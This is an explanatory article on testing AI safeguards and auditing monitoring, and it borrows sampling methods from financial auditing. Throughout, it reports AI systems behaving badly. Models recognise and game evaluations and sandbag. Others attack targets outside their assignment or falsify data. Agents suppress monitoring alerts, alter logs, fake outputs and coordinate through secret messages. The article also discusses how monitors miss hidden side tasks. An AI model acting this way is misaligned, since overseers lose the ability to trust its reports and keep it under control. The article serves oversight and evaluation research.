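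The bound applies only to a run without failures. If one attempt gets through, the testers need 93 attempts to support the 5% limit that 59 attempts without a failure would have supported. They also can't repair the fault, rerun the successful attack and add it to the other 58 passes, because the repair changes the safeguard and the count has to start again.

Attackers can try more than once. Even if a safeguard fails only 1% of the time, someone who makes 299 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Some testers therefore report the chance that an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. Gray Swan, a testing firm, measured indirect prompt injection, in which material that an agent reads contains malicious instructions. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against a version of Astra with safeguards on,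 compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the bound fails

The formula treats the tests as independent draws from the attempts that the safeguard will really face. AI safeguard tests rarely satisfy that assumption.

The testers may be weaker than the real adversaries. The imaginary company's monitor flagged 95 of 100 trial sessions but missed 80% of the real harmful ones. If the company improves the monitor, and the same staff write 100 new sessions that are all flagged, the upper bound on the miss rate is now 3%. But if the staff still don't spread harmful acts over many small steps, as the real agents do, the true miss rate could still be 80%. It could stay that high even if 1,000 more sessions of the same kind lowered the bound to about 0.3%.

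The attempts may also depend on one another. Three hundred prompts that rework ten basic ideas are closer to ten tests than to three hundred, so the upper confidence limit on the attack success rate may be nearer 26% than 1%. Attackers also learn from one another. A safeguard can withstand thousands of attempts until someone finds a universal jailbreak, which anyone who has it can then reuse.

The third problem is that test conditions may differ from those in use, and the Astra results show how much small differences can matter. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. It did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Those 20,000 runs give an upper limit of 0.015% for prompts with the explanation, but the rate without it was 0.17%, about eleven times as high.

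UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack outside software projects during difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. An assessor who ran 59 tests under the stricter instructions would have had about a 79% chance of seeing no violation.

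OpenAI had run its own test of whether models attack things outside their assignment. It gave them extremely hard cyber problems and planted a tempting target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary, since the test involved only two planted services. UK AISI then announced on 28 September that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models. Two tests of related behaviour, within weeks of each other, therefore ranked the models in opposite orders. Both results could be right, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's could easily overestimate how reliably Astra stays within its assignment.

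### One date or a whole period

Security auditors have a standard distinction between assessing controls on a single date and over a period. Many technology companies show customers a SOC 2 report, which gives an accountant's opinion on their controls. According to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, licensed, independent accountants use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to assess controls over an organisation's information systems. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a stated period, commonly between three months and a year.

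At the imaginary company, an auditor writing a Type 1 report as of 31 March would check that the monitor was connected, that a procedure for alerts existed and that staff had the authority to stop an agent. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor would also select alerts from across those months and look for evidence that staff had handled each one properly.

An adversarial test of a safeguard covers a short window, as a Type 1 report does, but it measures the safeguard's effect much more directly than either type of report. A Type 2 report covers the nights and weekends that a three-day test leaves out, but it normally contains little about a monitor's miss rate, so even the imaginary company could receive a clean one. An assessor therefore needs both the adversarial test and the kind of evidence a Type 2 report provides.

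The AICPA is revising its criteria, and public comments are due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### Extending a test to a later date

Financial auditors often test a control before the date their opinion refers to. They might test in September for an opinion as of 31 December, and then need evidence about the three months in between. Under the PCAOB's standard, the extra work depends on how risky the control is, what the earlier test found, how long the gap is and whether anything significant has changed. If there is little risk that the control has stopped working, asking the staff about the remaining months may be enough, because the September test already provided most of the evidence.

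Auditors can also rely on an old test of a fully automated control, such as a program that compares invoices with orders, because the program does the same thing every time. The company must control changes to the program well, and the auditor must verify that it hasn't changed.

Frontier AI systems do not stay the same for long. The change log of the Astra card shows that OpenAI had added two sibling models by 22 September and "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, by 29 September, so the model was in a new product less than four weeks after its release. The safeguards change too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. That is presumably good for safety, but an improved filter may still let through something that the old one blocked.

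To extend a test across such changes, an assessor would need a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions, its tools and its safeguards, and a way to check that record against the running system. The assessor and the developer would have to agree beforehand which changes require a retest. An automated set of attacks could run after each of those changes, provided the people training the model don't see the attacks. If versions changed every three weeks, 299 attempts per version would total roughly 5,000 a year, which software could handle but a small team of human experts could not.

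Even if the system hadn't changed between September and December, the assessor would still need some new attacks by human testers, because someone may have invented a new jailbreak in that time. An accounting rule that requires two signatures applies to much the same payments in both months. A record that the system is unchanged therefore supports less reliance on an old safeguard test than on an old test of the invoice program.

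The test itself can also change. METR expanded its set of tasks and moved its tests to different software, then reported the change and tested models again with the new set-up. Without those reruns, nobody could have told whether a difference in results came from the models or the test.

### Retesting every quarter

An assessor can also retest on a regular schedule. On 19 October, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, announced a joint offering (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, the startup's own standard for agents, and includes quarterly retests (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai calls the offering a promising step, but she runs Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit under AIUC-1.

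Combining an audit with testing makes sense. The auditors review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), another accredited firm, so they can see whether controls were in place and running. AIUC then tests how the agent behaves under attack. Schellman (2026) says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

A system that changes every three weeks goes through about four versions between quarterly tests, and each test covers only one of them. When a fault appears on a random day, the next test is six or seven weeks away on average, and possibly thirteen, and that test may not find it. Scenarios based on past incidents may not include the newest attacks. If a vendor builds its agent on another company's model, an update to that model can also change the agent, even if the vendor does nothing.

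*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the vendor chooses the certificate's scope, including which agent to certify and with which tools and data. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Its founders defend this arrangement by saying that AIUC would bear the losses if certified agents failed. That gives AIUC a reason to test strictly, at least for harms that lead to an insurance claim, but much less reason to look for harms to outsiders who never claim.

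Quarterly testing is better than one test at launch. For a frontier developer, it would work best as a backup to tests run after each significant change.

### Models that recognise a test

Frequent testing helps less if the model can tell when it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

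Later models have made the problem harder to dismiss. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In the test, the model understood that a high score might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% in the comparison runs. The model may have had no wish to sandbag, or it may have realised that Apollo was checking for it.

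Apollo found expressions of awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's when both models used the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest effort, the figure was 50.6%. Given these rates and the short testing window, Apollo believed the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

Suppose testers run 300 attempts and see no failures, which puts an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. If the model shows awareness of being tested in half of the attempts and the testers discard those, 150 remain and the limit rises to 2%. The limit should be higher still if the model recognised some of the remaining tests without mentioning it.

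In August, Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested. The model may therefore have noticed less, or only mentioned less of what it noticed. The same study found no confirmed cases of sabotage of safety research among four models, but two of them often refused to take part in such research, which gives testers little evidence of how those models would have done the work.

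Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake, the 12% figure overstates the danger. But in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, and then acted outside their instructions. UK AISI is running further experiments on this.

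Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of these runs, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than the 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding every task on which either model showed awareness hardly changed the comparison. This is better evidence than a staged temptation, but the flags come from an automated monitor, which needs its own tests with planted violations.

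Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that assessors must find a way to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't let assessors anticipate new problems. He is surely right about rare harms. A harm that occurs once in a million sessions will almost never appear in a sample of a thousand, so an assessor has to try to provoke it, even at the risk that the model detects the test.

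### Tests with the safeguards off

UK AISI ran its attack simulations on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Classifiers are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. The 12% figure therefore describes the model without these classifiers and does not measure how many of the attacks OpenAI's full set of safeguards would have stopped.

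UK AISI has done the same in other cyber tests to measure a model's underlying ability, and notes that these conditions don't reflect the public's access to the model. Many of OpenAI's own tests in the Astra card also leave out production safeguards. These include its main jailbreak tests, which OpenAI notes measure only one layer of protection.

A good result under these conditions is useful because a model that rarely tries to do harm leaves less for the outer safeguards to catch. To find out what those safeguards add, testers have to run the same attempts with and without them. Testers have sometimes had the access to do this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested models with and without mitigations.

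The Astra card contains one comparison of this kind. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces and counted unintended outcomes, such as leaked data or unapproved purchases. It then repeated the tests with a confirmation policy, an instruction telling the model when to stop and ask the user.

| Model | Unintended outcomes without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
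| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

The same control cut GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes by more than half but barely reduced those of Astra, the newer model, and that small reduction could be due to chance. An assessor who had measured the control's effect on Sol in the summer and assumed it would carry over to Astra in September would have been wrong.

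## What can be learned by reviewing a sample of exceptions?

An assessor has to review the records of exceptions to learn what a developer's staff did with the alerts that came in once a model was in use, because adversarial tests can't show this. There are often too many records to read, but financial auditors have long had rules for judging a whole set of records from a sample. American auditors follow PCAOB's *AS 2315*. Ireland, Britain and Australia use national versions of an international standard, ISA 530, such as IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022).

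Over five months, the imaginary company's coding agents complete 1,000,000 runs (a run is one session of work by one agent). The company has improved its monitor, which flags 2,000 of these runs. An assessor wants to know whether staff handled the alerts properly.

### Listing the exceptions

The assessor first defines the population, the set of cases that the sample is supposed to represent. Exceptions include alerts, overrides, approved departures and incidents, and each kind can be mishandled in a different way. Someone has to open an alert within the hour and judge it correctly. An override, in which an employee lets an agent do something that a filter had blocked, needs a person with the authority to allow it and a recorded reason. An approved departure, such as permission to run an agent without the monitor for a week, needs an end date that someone enforces, and an incident needs a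 repair.

It is better to sample each kind of exception separately than to draw one sample from all of them. Suppose the company has 2,000 alerts, 150 overrides, 40 approved departures and 10 incidents. A random sample of 60 from all 2,200 would contain about 55 alerts and have a three-in-four chance of containing no incidents. Sampling each kind separately allows the reviewer to read all ten incidents. The PCAOB has similar rules for testing account balances. Auditors may divide the items into groups of the same kind, and they should individually examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample.

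The list must also be complete, and sampling from it can't establish that. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that has shipped goods without recording the sale. An auditor who samples recorded sales will never find the missing one, so the auditor has to start from the shipping documents and look for the matching sale. At the imaginary company, the assessor could start from the monitor's raw output and check that every flag led to a ticket in the security team's system. The assessor could also compare the flags with records of staff interventions. ITPro reports that Apollo's access at OpenAI will include both intervention records and flagged behaviours. If staff stopped a run that has no flag, either the list of flags has a gap or somebody noticed the problem by other means.

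### Drawing the sample and checking each case

Before looking at any cases, the assessor sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations that would still support the planned conclusion. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the auditor wants a high degree of assurance and has no other tests of the control, and 10% or more if the auditor will also rely on other evidence. The rate can be above zero because a deviation need not lead to an error. For example, the manager may have been willing to approve a payment that lacks the required signature, and an alert left unopened for three hours may concern a harmless run.

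Every alert must have a chance of being selected, and ideally the sample covers the whole period, including nights and weekends. The assessor, not the company, should draw the random numbers. The assessor would also be wise to copy the tickets before drawing the sample, so that nobody can edit the selected ones.

For each case, the assessor then checks how long detection took, how quickly the alert reached someone who could act, and whether that person resolved the problem. A September incident at OpenAI shows what the record of a case might contain. During training, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person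 began to review the alert three minutes later. Those times are good, but they cover only detection and the start of the response. An assessor would also need to know when someone cut off the model's access, when the company repaired the misconfiguration, and whether anyone searched other runs for the same exploit.

Some records will be missing or unreadable. The FRC, which regulates auditors in Britain, lets an auditor replace a selected item only if the test doesn't apply to it, such as a ticket opened by mistake and then cancelled. If the test does apply but the auditor can't carry it out by any suitable means, the item counts as a deviation. The PCAOB's rule is nearly the same. This strict rule would be valuable for AI assessments, where a developer may withhold a transcript to protect its trade secrets. Even if the developer has a good reason, the assessor still hasn't seen the control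 work in that case.

### What sixty alerts can show

Suppose the assessor reviews 60 of the 2,000 alerts and finds k deviations. The deviation rate in the sample is the best estimate of the rate among all the alerts, but the true rate could be higher. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a sample of 60 would contain k or fewer deviations only 5% of the time. If k is zero, this limit is the zero-failure bound.

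| Deviations among 60 alerts | Best estimate | 95% upper limit | Upper limit as a number of alerts out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 97 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 153 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% | about 200 |

The PCAOB uses the same sample size in its illustration. With a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low, while an auditor who finds two or more may conclude that the risk is too high. The illustration leaves out the case of exactly one deviation. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one deviation about 19% of the time, which is above the 5% to 10% risk that the PCAOB says an auditor might accept when a lot depends on the sample.

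One deviation in a single sample of 93 alerts would support the 5% limit, but an assessor who draws the last 33 only after finding a deviation gives the company two chances to pass. If the true rate is 5%, this raises the probability of passing wrongly from 4.6% to 7.3%. An assessor can allow for this by planning both stages in advance with somewhat larger samples.

The cause of a deviation matters as well as the number of deviations. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether a deviation came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or something deliberate, and deliberate cases call for a much wider inquiry. An analyst who closes alerts unread to meet a quota has probably done so on other days too. Companies will prefer to call a bad case a one-off, but IAASA's standard allows a deviation to be treated as an "anomaly" only if it is demonstrably unrepresentative of the rest.

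A further difficulty is that most of the 60 alerts are false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the million runs were harmful and the monitor caught 80 of them. Harmful runs then make up 4% of the alerts, so a sample of 60 contains only two or three. Suppose also that staff handle every false alarm correctly but mishandle half of the real ones, perhaps because real ones are harder to judge. Only 2% of all alerts are then mishandled, and the sample has a 30% chance of containing none of them. The assessor would then report, correctly, that at most 4.9% of alerts had deviations, even though staff had mishandled 40 of the 80 harmful runs that the monitor caught. To guard against this, the assessor should review all the alerts that staff confirmed as harmful and take a separate, larger sample of those they dismissed. The assessor should judge the dismissed alerts afresh from the raw record, because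 a wrongly dismissed alert looks just like a false alarm in the ticketing system.

### The runs that nobody flagged

A review of exceptions tests how staff handle alerts, but it reveals almost nothing about harm that never raised one. The monitor missed 20 harmful runs, and even reading all 2,000 alerts wouldn't reveal them. IAASA's standard calls this non-sampling risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for a reason unrelated to the size or luck of the sample.

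The 20 missed runs lie among 998,000 unflagged ones. If the assessor reviews n of these at random, each missed run escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/998,000. For a 95% chance of finding at least one:

(1 − n/998,000)^20 ≈ 0.05

n ≈ 139,000

Reviewing that many runs at five minutes each would take one person about six years of full-time work. The calculation also depends on reviewers recognising harm whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, they need about 278,000 reviews.

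A smaller sample with no harmful runs is hard to interpret. If reviewers find none in 3,000 unflagged runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful runs is 0.1%. Across all 998,000 unflagged runs, even that rate would mean about 1,000 harmful ones, more than twelve times as many as the monitor caught.

### Looking past the alerts

Assessors can reduce the work by concentrating on the runs most likely to be harmful. The PCAOB lets financial auditors do something similar by sampling in proportion to size, so a million-dollar invoice is far more likely to be selected than a hundred-dollar one. The Australian version of the standard, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling*, has an appendix on value-weighted selection. An AI assessor might favour runs in which the agent held passwords, could reach the internet or changed a logging setting. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged runs meet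 criteria like these, and 10 of the 20 missed runs are among them. Reviewing about 5,200 runs chosen at random from that group would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missed run, compared with 139,000 reviews across all unflagged runs.

Sampling high-risk runs more heavily saves work only if the assessor can guess well where the harm is. An auditor can read the amount on an invoice, but an assessor can't read the danger of an agent's run in the same way. If the assessor relies on the monitor's own suspicion scores, the runs that fooled the monitor most thoroughly will be the least likely to be selected, so part of the sample should still be random. The assessor also has to correct for the uneven selection by projecting each group's results separately and adding them up. If reviewers read one in four of the high-risk runs and one in a thousand of the others, each harmful run they find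 counts as four in the first group and a thousand in the second. Happening to find or miss a single harmful run in the second group can therefore change the estimate enormously.

Purely random samples of ordinary work are more useful for common misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts, many more than a person would normally read in an audit, to find out how often coding agents misbehave in actual use. That approach suits behaviour such as cheating on a task, apologising and cheating again, which may be common. But a sample of 8,600 from the imaginary company's unflagged runs would have about a 16% chance of including any of the 20 harmful ones. Developers can have other AI models read far more transcripts than people could, but those models are monitors too and will also miss some misbehaviour.

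Another remedy is to compare the logs with records that the monitoring system didn't create. If the company's computing bill shows 1,003,000 runs and the monitor's log contains only 1,000,000, the assessor can tell that 3,000 runs weren't monitored without reading any of them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the topics of Anthropic's August 2026 report include an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. A list of alerts would not have included anything those agents did.

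Reports from people can also serve as an independent record. Suppose the monitor flagged 80 harmful runs, and the company's employees, without seeing its output, reported ten, eight of which it had flagged. If the ten are typical, the monitor catches about 80% of harmful runs, so the total is about 100. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake from two separate catches. With only ten reports the estimate is rough, and a total of 160 would still be consistent with them at 95% confidence. Employees and monitors also both tend to catch blatant misbehaviour, so even with more reports, the overlap between them will probably be too high and the estimated total too low.

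All such comparisons require records that the agents can't alter. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a complaint that cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In a post of 6 October, summarised in METR's *Updates*, METR argued that developers should protect the tools for observing AI systems as critical security infrastructure, because these systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A billing record held by an outside cloud company would be harder for an agent to change than a log on the server where the agent works.

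### Agents that act together

The figures for the 60 alerts treat each alert as a separate case, an assumption that fails when agents communicate with one another. In the attack on Hugging Face, several hundred agents exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about cheating on a cybersecurity test, according to an independent review cited in Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

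Suppose the 60 sampled alerts come from 12 groups of linked agents, five alerts from each, and an analyst who has judged one alert in a group closes the other four in the same way. The assessor has then seen only 12 independent decisions. If all 12 were correct, the upper limit on the deviation rate is 22%, compared with 4.9% for 60 independent decisions. If the decisions within a group are only partly alike, the limit falls between these two figures. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per group and r is the correlation between them. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the 60 alerts are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 14%.

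Individual runs are also harder to judge when agents are linked. One agent may look for a password, another may copy a file and a third may send it out, and each run could seem innocent to a reviewer who reads it alone. One of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September involved models sharing files between collaborating agents without authorisation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). In such cases, assessors would do better to sample whole groups of agents that worked on the same task or exchanged messages. But they can only identify these groups if the company has a record of the messages, and agents that use a hidden channel may leave none.

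When agents are linked, past misses also predict future ones less reliably. Twenty missed runs in five months looks like a rate of four a month. But if all 20 belonged to one small swarm, there might be none in the next five months, or several hundred from a single swarm.

### Why a tolerable rate fits catastrophes badly

Accounting errors can be added up. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in one-twentieth of the items projects $60,000 for the whole account and compares that with the acceptable total. Investors mostly care about the total, so they lose little if auditors let some small errors through.

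Harm from AI agents may be spread much less evenly. Ninety-nine late alerts about harmless runs have almost no consequences, but one late alert about an agent inside a hospital's network could lead to deaths. A 5% deviation rate counts every late alert equally. If that rate held for the 80 harmful runs that the monitor caught, staff would mishandle four of them. That might be acceptable if the runs did nothing worse than delete test files, but not if any one of them could cause a disaster.

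Lowering the tolerable rate doesn't help the assessor much. Suppose the company expects another 80 harmful alerts in the next five months and wants a 95% chance that staff will handle every one correctly. The deviation rate would have to be below about 0.064%. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the assessor would need to test nearly 4,700 alerts and find no deviations, but the company has only 2,000.

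Auditors avoid part of this problem by examining every item that could be material by itself. An AI assessor can likewise examine every recorded incident and every alert about the most dangerous systems, and can treat any deviation among them as a fault to explain, whatever the overall deviation rate. But this only covers cases somebody has already recognised as dangerous. For the rest, the assessor needs evidence that a single mistake by staff won't lead to disaster, for example because the agent had no route to the outside network.

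### Are the incident records complete?

An incident enters a developer's records only after someone notices it. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for handling misaligned behaviour, along with six reports covering the previous six months. According to The Korea Times, employees flag possible incidents, the safety and alignment teams investigate them, and OpenAI then decides which ones to publish. The company said the reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs. An assessor therefore can't use the published reports as the population for a sample.

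OpenAI promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. That should lead it to disclose more of the cases it knows about, but not those that no employee noticed. Reuters adds that AI companies have often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

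METR wants outsiders to examine the internal records. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, it called for systematic investigations of serious incidents, led or reviewed by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then METR had documented 44 incidents across the large AI companies in which agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from test environments or fabricated results.

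METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* goes further by proposing to analyse a developer's internal incidents and to ask whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks misalignment flags over the course of reinforcement learning to spot emerging behaviours. If the flags become rarer, the model may be misbehaving less, or training may have taught it to misbehave in ways that the monitors don't flag. An assessor couldn't determine which had happened from a complete list of incidents, but might be able to from the training data.

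On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says that is more incidents than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

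OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address misaligned behaviour since the Hugging Face attack, and he pointed to its technical report, a separate independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office. In the passages that news outlets quote, he neither confirms nor disputes the figure of 80.

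Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", but even if that figure is right, its meaning is unclear. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 are cases OpenAI itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some could be as minor as an agent opening a web page it shouldn't have. It is also unclear whether a swarm counts once or several hundred times. METR's count of 44 incidents isn't comparable, since it covers several companies and includes faked results. No one has said how many test runs the 80 came from, so the rate can't be calculated. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, and the complaint says the company responded to subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

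If true, the allegation would still matter to an assessor, because the published cases would be a small part of what OpenAI knew. An assessor with access to about 80 cases could read every one instead of sampling them, record how OpenAI found each case and how long that took, and check whether the list includes the incidents that outsiders discovered on their own. If some of those were missing, the list would probably also lack incidents that nobody outside the company has found.

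## When can an assessor rely on an automated monitor?

Nobody can read all of the imaginary company's million runs, so most of what its staff know about them comes from the monitor. To rely on the monitor is to accept its silence about 998,000 runs as evidence that they contained little harm. Before doing that, an assessor should establish five things:

1. The monitor receives all the activity in which harm could occur.
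2. The agents can't alter the logs.
3. The assessor knows the monitor's miss rate and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless runs that it flags.
4. Alerts reach someone who acts on them in time.
5. The company records every change to the monitor.

A few months without a detected problem can't replace testing the monitor. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor must test a control directly and may not infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts.

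### What the monitor receives

A monitor can't flag a run that never reaches it. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports outside researchers' estimate that about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If harmful runs were spread evenly across all of this traffic, a monitor that caught 99% of the harmful runs it received would catch 74% to 93% of all harmful runs. It would catch a smaller share if harmful runs were more common in the unmonitored traffic, for instance because new tools go into use before anyone connects them to the monitor.

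The estimate describes the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was expanding it, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In September OpenAI said that it now had "universal monitoring" of Astra and similar models inside the company, and that it had added monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools. An assessor could check the claim of universal monitoring against a computing bill or another record that the monitoring team doesn't produce.

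The researchers also found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system itself, and OpenAI says it has since patched all those that affected its production safeguards.

### Whether the logs are true

Even with full coverage, a monitor may be reading a false record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of the Hugging Face attack by Greenblatt and two METR researchers. Of the about 1,300 transcripts they had, each recording one agent's run, more than 96 (over 7%) contained false outputs that agents had produced on purpose.

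The false outputs the investigators saw were small trials and easy to notice. Agents also changed some logs they could reach, but the transcripts didn't come from those logs, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in editing the original records. The monitoring data therefore stayed intact, at least for the week under study.

The 7% is more serious than the same rate of random errors would be, because deliberate changes are more likely to affect the runs an assessor most needs to read. If a faulty disk corrupted 7% of a company's records, it would mostly damage records of harmless runs, because most runs are harmless.

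In October, METR called for treating observability tools, the software that records and displays what AI systems do, as security-critical infrastructure. In practice, this would probably mean that agents hold no credentials for the system that stores the log, very few employees can change the monitor's settings, and someone gets an alarm if records stop arriving. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* similarly recommends moving the record out of the agents' reach.

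An assessor can test this too, by having a test agent carry out a known list of actions and comparing the log with the list. Financial auditors have a related duty. Amendments to the PCAOB's standards (Federal Register, 2024) set out how far auditors must evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company gives them in electronic form, and emphasize controls over information technology.

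### Seeded tests

The most direct way to measure a monitor's miss rate is a seeded test, in which the assessor places a known violation in the monitored stream and checks whether the monitor flags it. At the imaginary company, the assessor might have an agent copy a file of fake passwords at an unannounced time during ordinary work. The assessor then notes whether the monitor raised an alert, when an analyst opened it and what the analyst did, so one seed tests coverage, detection and response together.

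The analysts shouldn't know when planted test cases are coming, or they will read more carefully than usual. But someone senior has to know, so that staff don't shut down real systems because of a fake break-in.

If the monitor catches all 299 seeds, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure bound. If it misses three, the best estimate is 1% and the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

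These limits apply only to violations like the seeds. Suppose the 299 seeded sessions consisted of roughly 100 in which an agent copied passwords, 100 in which it switched off logging and 100 in which it entered a system without permission. The test then supports a limit no lower than about 3% for each kind. If nearly all violations by the company's real agents involve copying passwords, 3% is the relevant figure.

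Violations that nobody thought to seed are a bigger problem. If s is the share of real violations that resemble the seeds, then:

overall miss rate = s × (miss rate on violations like the seeds) + (1 − s) × (miss rate on the rest)

If 70% of real violations resemble the ones planted to test the monitor, and the monitor misses 1% of those, its overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%, because the test doesn't show how many of the other 30% it misses. Planting more violations of the same kinds won't narrow that range. The assessor also doesn't know what share of real violations resemble the planted ones.

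Seeded test cases taken from real misbehaviour help somewhat. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes MALT, a public dataset of natural and prompted behaviours that threaten the integrity of tests, and says that UK AISI has used it to test how reliably different monitors detect problems. But a dataset of natural misbehaviour contains only cases that somebody detected, so it will tend to leave out the kinds that both monitors and people miss.

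### How METR measures monitors

Another option is to have AI agents commit the violations. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a prototype. An agent receives a main task, such as a programming exercise, and a hidden side task that it should complete without alerting a monitor. The side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a list to installing a software package with a known severe security flaw. A second model, acting as the monitor, reads the main task and the transcript and estimates the probability that the agent was doing something besides the main task. METR set the flagging threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs in which the agent did only the main task.

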